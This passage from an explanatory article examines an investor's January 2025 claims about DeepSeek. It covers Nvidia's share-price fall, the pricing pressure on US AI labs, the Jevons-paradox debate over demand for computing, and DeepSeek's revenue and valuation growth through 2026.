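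All these models are now obsolete. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3 vs o3* listed o3 at $8 per million output tokens in April 2026, less than four times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 95% on ARC-AGI, according to LLM Stats. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), so even a real lead at equal cost in January 2025 would probably have been brief.

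## Nvidia's fall and the threat to US labs

On 27 January 2025, Das posted on X that Nvidia's shares had fallen 12.7%, a loss of about $430 billion, "because of DeepSeek". He pointed out that the loss was close to the $500 billion announced days earlier for Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. In his interview with Business Insider, he explained why he thought DeepSeek also threatened the US labs.

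Das's figures were sound, and DeepSeek did trigger Nvidia's fall. But the fear behind it, that AI companies would need far fewer Nvidia chips, proved wrong. By October 2026 Nvidia was worth about twice as much, and DeepSeek was raising billions of dollars after a surge in its computing costs. Das's warning about prices has proved more accurate, although DeepSeek earned very little from its cheap models for more than a year.

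### The $430 billion and the $500 billion

*DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Nvidia closed almost 17% down, having lost nearly $600 billion. Those figures imply that the company had been worth about $3.5 trillion. A 12.7% fall from that level is about $445 billion, so Das's $430 billion was slightly low but consistent with his percentage. He had evidently used a price from before the close. His figure was 86% of the Stargate sum, but the final loss exceeded that sum by about 20%.

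The two sums measure different things. Market capitalisation is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. Only a small fraction of the shares trade on a given day, but the latest price sets the value of them all. Nobody received the $600 billion, and the fall did not reduce Nvidia's cash. Shareholders who did not sell could recover their losses if the price rose again. By 21 February the shares had regained most of the loss, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*.

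Stargate was a plan to spend $500 billion on buildings, power and chips over four years. Schwartz and Garfinkle describe it as a partnership between OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, championed by President Trump. Its backers would have to raise the money, and some of it would probably go to Nvidia through sales.

A company's market value can move by such amounts because it depends on profits expected many years ahead. A simple formula estimates the value by dividing next year's profit by the gap between the yearly return investors demand and the yearly growth they expect. If they demand 10% and expect profits to grow by 7% a year indefinitely, the gap is 3 percentage points and the company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 6.4%, the gap widens to 3.6 points and the value drops by 17%, even though the company has lost no orders. Das's comparison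 shows the scale of the loss, but it does not mean that DeepSeek had destroyed nearly a Stargate's worth of investment.

### DeepSeek as the cause

Reporters Bergman and Kahn agreed with Das about the trigger, attributing the sell-off to fears that companies could stay ahead in AI while spending much less on chips. The losses extended well beyond Nvidia, and Nolan put the total for US technology shares at $1 trillion.

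The timing is harder to explain. When Nvidia fell, the V3 paper was 32 days old and R1 was a week old. DeepSeek had released R1 on a US public holiday, so investors had already had four full trading days to react. DeepSeek published nothing over the weekend before the fall that changed the estimates of its costs, though its app was drawing far more attention. "Because of DeepSeek" is therefore correct but incomplete, since the post does not specify whether investors were reacting to the training cost, the prices, the quality of R1 or each other.

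Some of what investors read was wrong. On the day of the fall, Kahn wrote that R1 was small enough to run on a laptop. The full model was as large as V3, which was far too big for that. DeepSeek had also released much smaller models trained on R1's output, and only those could run on ordinary laptops. Investors who mistakenly believed that a laptop could run a rival to o1 had good reason to sell Nvidia shares.

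### The threat to the labs' business model

Das told Bergman that DeepSeek had released an open model near the state of the art, "priced far below anything the US labs had planned". He called this a threat to the labs' business model "even in the face of the declining costs of LLMs" (large language models).

The last point matters because AI prices had been falling for years without ruining the labs. A lab pays for training once and recovers the money from the difference between each token's price and its running cost. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on training, charges $10 per million tokens and pays $4 per million to run the model. It has to sell about 17 trillion tokens to break even. If the price and the running cost both halve, it has to sell about 33 trillion, which it may manage because cheaper tokens attract more use. But if a rival forces the price down to $5 while the running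 cost stays at $4, it has to sell 100 trillion. A lab can manage falling costs it has planned for, but the danger Das described was that prices would fall faster than the labs expected.

Open weights made this worse for US labs. They could not wait for DeepSeek to run out of money or raise its prices, because other companies could sell the same model. DeepSeek does not seem to have been selling at a loss either. In March 2025 it published a calculation for one day's traffic in which its theoretical profit was 545% of its costs. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, notes that the calculation assumed every user paid the full list price, which they did not, but the result still left plenty of room for discounts and free use.

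His phrase about what the US labs "had planned" is difficult to check because they don't publish their price plans. R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much per output token as o1, and Bernstein Research, quoted by Bergman, estimated that OpenAI's models cost 20 to 40 times as much as comparable DeepSeek models. But o3-mini, which OpenAI announced before R1 came out and released after it, cost only twice as much per token as R1. Either OpenAI had already planned a much lower price than Das supposed, or it cut the price in response to R1, which would support his argument.

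Other investors shared this worry. Umesh Padval of Thomvest Ventures told Schwartz and Garfinkle that open models could put pressure on companies like OpenAI that had raised money at high valuations and depended heavily on consumers. Aaron Jacobson of NEA, which had decided not to invest in OpenAI, called DeepSeek "a gut check relative to valuations". Hadley Harris of Eniac Ventures, a smaller firm that had not invested in the big labs, welcomed the news because startups building on AI models would pay less for them. These opinions mostly suited the firms' own investments, whereas Das's did not suit Menlo's stake in Anthropic.

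### Jon Turow's reply

Jon Turow, a partner at Madrona Ventures, disagreed with Das in the same article. He did not see DeepSeek as a direct threat to the market position of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. He argued that their advantage came from continually pushing the frontier and that, as always, they would be in trouble if they slowed down.

The disagreement is about how much customers will pay for the best model when one that is a few months behind costs a fraction as much. If they will pay a lot, a lab can recover its training costs while it leads and then train the next model. The lead is worth little if a good model is enough for most of their work.

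A follower may also learn from the leader. In January 2025, Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital had invested in OpenAI, complained that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of leading US ones. Sacra cites an October 2026 report in The Information that DeepSeek had used outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop a new version of its V4.1-Flash model. The report is unconfirmed. If it is correct, it supports both sides of the argument, because the US lab was still ahead, as Turow expected, but its spending also made it cheaper for a rival to catch up.

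### The Jevons paradox

The replies about Nvidia concerned demand for computing power. Das is not known to have said how much AI labs would need, so these arguments are responses to the investors who sold Nvidia shares, not to a forecast by him.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that total consumption of a resource tends to rise when technology makes its use more efficient. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, likewise argued that cheaper models would make demand for using AI grow faster. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, compared computing to a gas, which expands to fill the space available, and wrote that the markets were "getting it wrong".

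The paradox holds only if demand responds strongly enough to price. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task to a tenth, and the price falls in proportion. Total computing then rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. If they run three times as many, it falls by 70%. Kahn thought a strong response was likely because cost had kept large organisations from using AI more widely, especially the expensive reasoning models.

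Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that much of the money going into AI data centres was for inference, or running finished models for users, and would still be needed even if training became cheaper. Reasoning models add to this demand because they generate long chains of text. Huang blamed the sell-off on the mistaken belief that a lab trains a model once and then only runs it. He argued, as Nolan reported, that teaching models to reason after the initial training also takes a great deal of computing power.

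Huang had an interest in saying so, but Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. Kahn quotes him as saying that everyone would still prefer more computing power for training, for experiments and for asking a model the same question many times. A lab that finds a more efficient method can spend less, or it can spend as much as before and build something better.

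Even if these arguments were right, Nvidia might not benefit. Its most powerful chips had their clearest advantage in training, while AMD, Groq, Google and Amazon offered chips for inference. Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI chips in data centres, according to Kahn, who noted that its sales could keep rising even if its share of a growing market fell.

### Nvidia and the demand for computing since 2025

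Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion at the close on 27 January 2025. In October 2026 its shares were at a record high and it was worth close to $6 trillion, according to *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. It had just given a strong revenue forecast and announced the largest share buyback in history. Its valuation, presumably relative to profits, was still near its lowest in several years, which suggests the rise came from higher profits rather than growing enthusiasm for the shares.

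Events the following month showed that a one-day loss in dollars is a poor measure of demand for chips. Huang resigned after reports about his private life, and the shares fell as much as 14% before recovering slightly, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*. The company lost about $800 billion in market value that week, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). It gained more than $950 billion in one day when Huang returned as chief executive, according to *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Both sums exceed the DeepSeek loss, but Nvidia had become a much larger company, and its one-day fall in January 2025 was larger in percentage terms than the one after the resignation.

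DeepSeek's history is good evidence that efficient labs still want more chips. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) reports that the company had long refused outside investment, but rising computing costs forced it to reconsider. Much of the new demand comes from AI agents, which work through files, code and tools for long periods. Sacra reports that DeepSeek's agent application, Harness, had 1.54 million daily users in early November 2026 and processed about 92 trillion tokens a day. If both figures cover the same people, that is about 60 million tokens per user per day.

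On OpenRouter, weekly use of DeepSeek's models grew about 34-fold between early January and late July 2026, from 0.31 trillion tokens to 10.5 trillion. Some of that growth may have replaced use of other models, so it does not measure total demand.

Better models and the spread of agents probably did at least as much as low prices to raise demand. DeepSeek raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times in late summer 2026. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) then doubled from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September. When revenue rises after a price increase, customers are usually not very sensitive to price, but the Jevons paradox occurs only when they are. Two months are too few to settle the matter, and sales were growing quickly anyway. Nadella was right that demand would grow, though perhaps only partly for the reason he gave.

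### Prices and DeepSeek's revenue

US labs lowered their prices, as Das had expected. By April 2026, OpenAI's o3 cost less than a seventh as much per output token as the weaker o1 had in January 2025. But prices had been falling before DeepSeek, and nobody can say how much of the drop DeepSeek caused.

At first, DeepSeek took almost no money directly from the US labs. Sacra estimates its revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $7 million. That figure understates the effect of its models, because open weights let people use them without paying DeepSeek. Sacra regards Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are also Chinese developers of open models, as DeepSeek's most direct competitors. It describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the benchmark for premium business customers. Some of those customers choose the two US labs because of security reviews and concerns about where their data goes, so a low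 token price does little to win them over.

Open weights also held down DeepSeek's own prices less than one would expect. Sacra puts its gross margin on sales to developers at 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, so the direct cost of serving them was about 17% of the price. Competitors can copy the model but not necessarily DeepSeek's skill at running it cheaply, so DeepSeek can match their prices and still make a large profit. Together with the later price rises, this margin weakens the idea that open models must drive prices down to cost. It is consistent with Das's claim, which was only that DeepSeek was cheaper than the US labs had planned for.

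### DeepSeek's valuation

Das's estimate that DeepSeek would be worth up to $10 billion as a US startup had no market price to confirm it for more than a year. When DeepSeek opened to outside investors in April 2026, the starting figure was also around $10 billion, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Prepares for $71 Billion IPO Amid Rising Valuation* (2026). It then rose quickly:

| Date | Stage | Valuation |
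|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Das's estimate for a comparable US startup | up to $10 billion |
| April 2026 | Opening to outside investors | about $10 billion |
| June 2026 | First round closes | about $52 billion |
| July 2026 | Talks on a second round | $71 billion |
| November 2026 | Company records after the second round | $91.7 billion |

The June figure comes from Sacra, which took it from a regulatory filing. *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives the July figure and rounds the June figure to $50 billion. In October, *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had raised about $15 billion after increasing its target twice.

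Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which drew on registration records, gives the latest valuation as 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount raised, but the new investors' 17.3% stake, held through a joint investment vehicle, is worth about 106 billion yuan at that valuation. That is close to the final target of 105.5 billion yuan given in earlier reports.

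Das's figure looks reasonable beside the April valuation, although his was for a hypothetical American company, whereas DeepSeek is Chinese and had done fifteen more months of work by then. The jump to $52 billion within about two months suggests that the April valuation was too low. At $91.7 billion, investors were paying about 90 times DeepSeek's annualised revenue for September. They can earn a return only if DeepSeek's profits become very large, so they have a reason to want higher prices, as investors in the US labs do.
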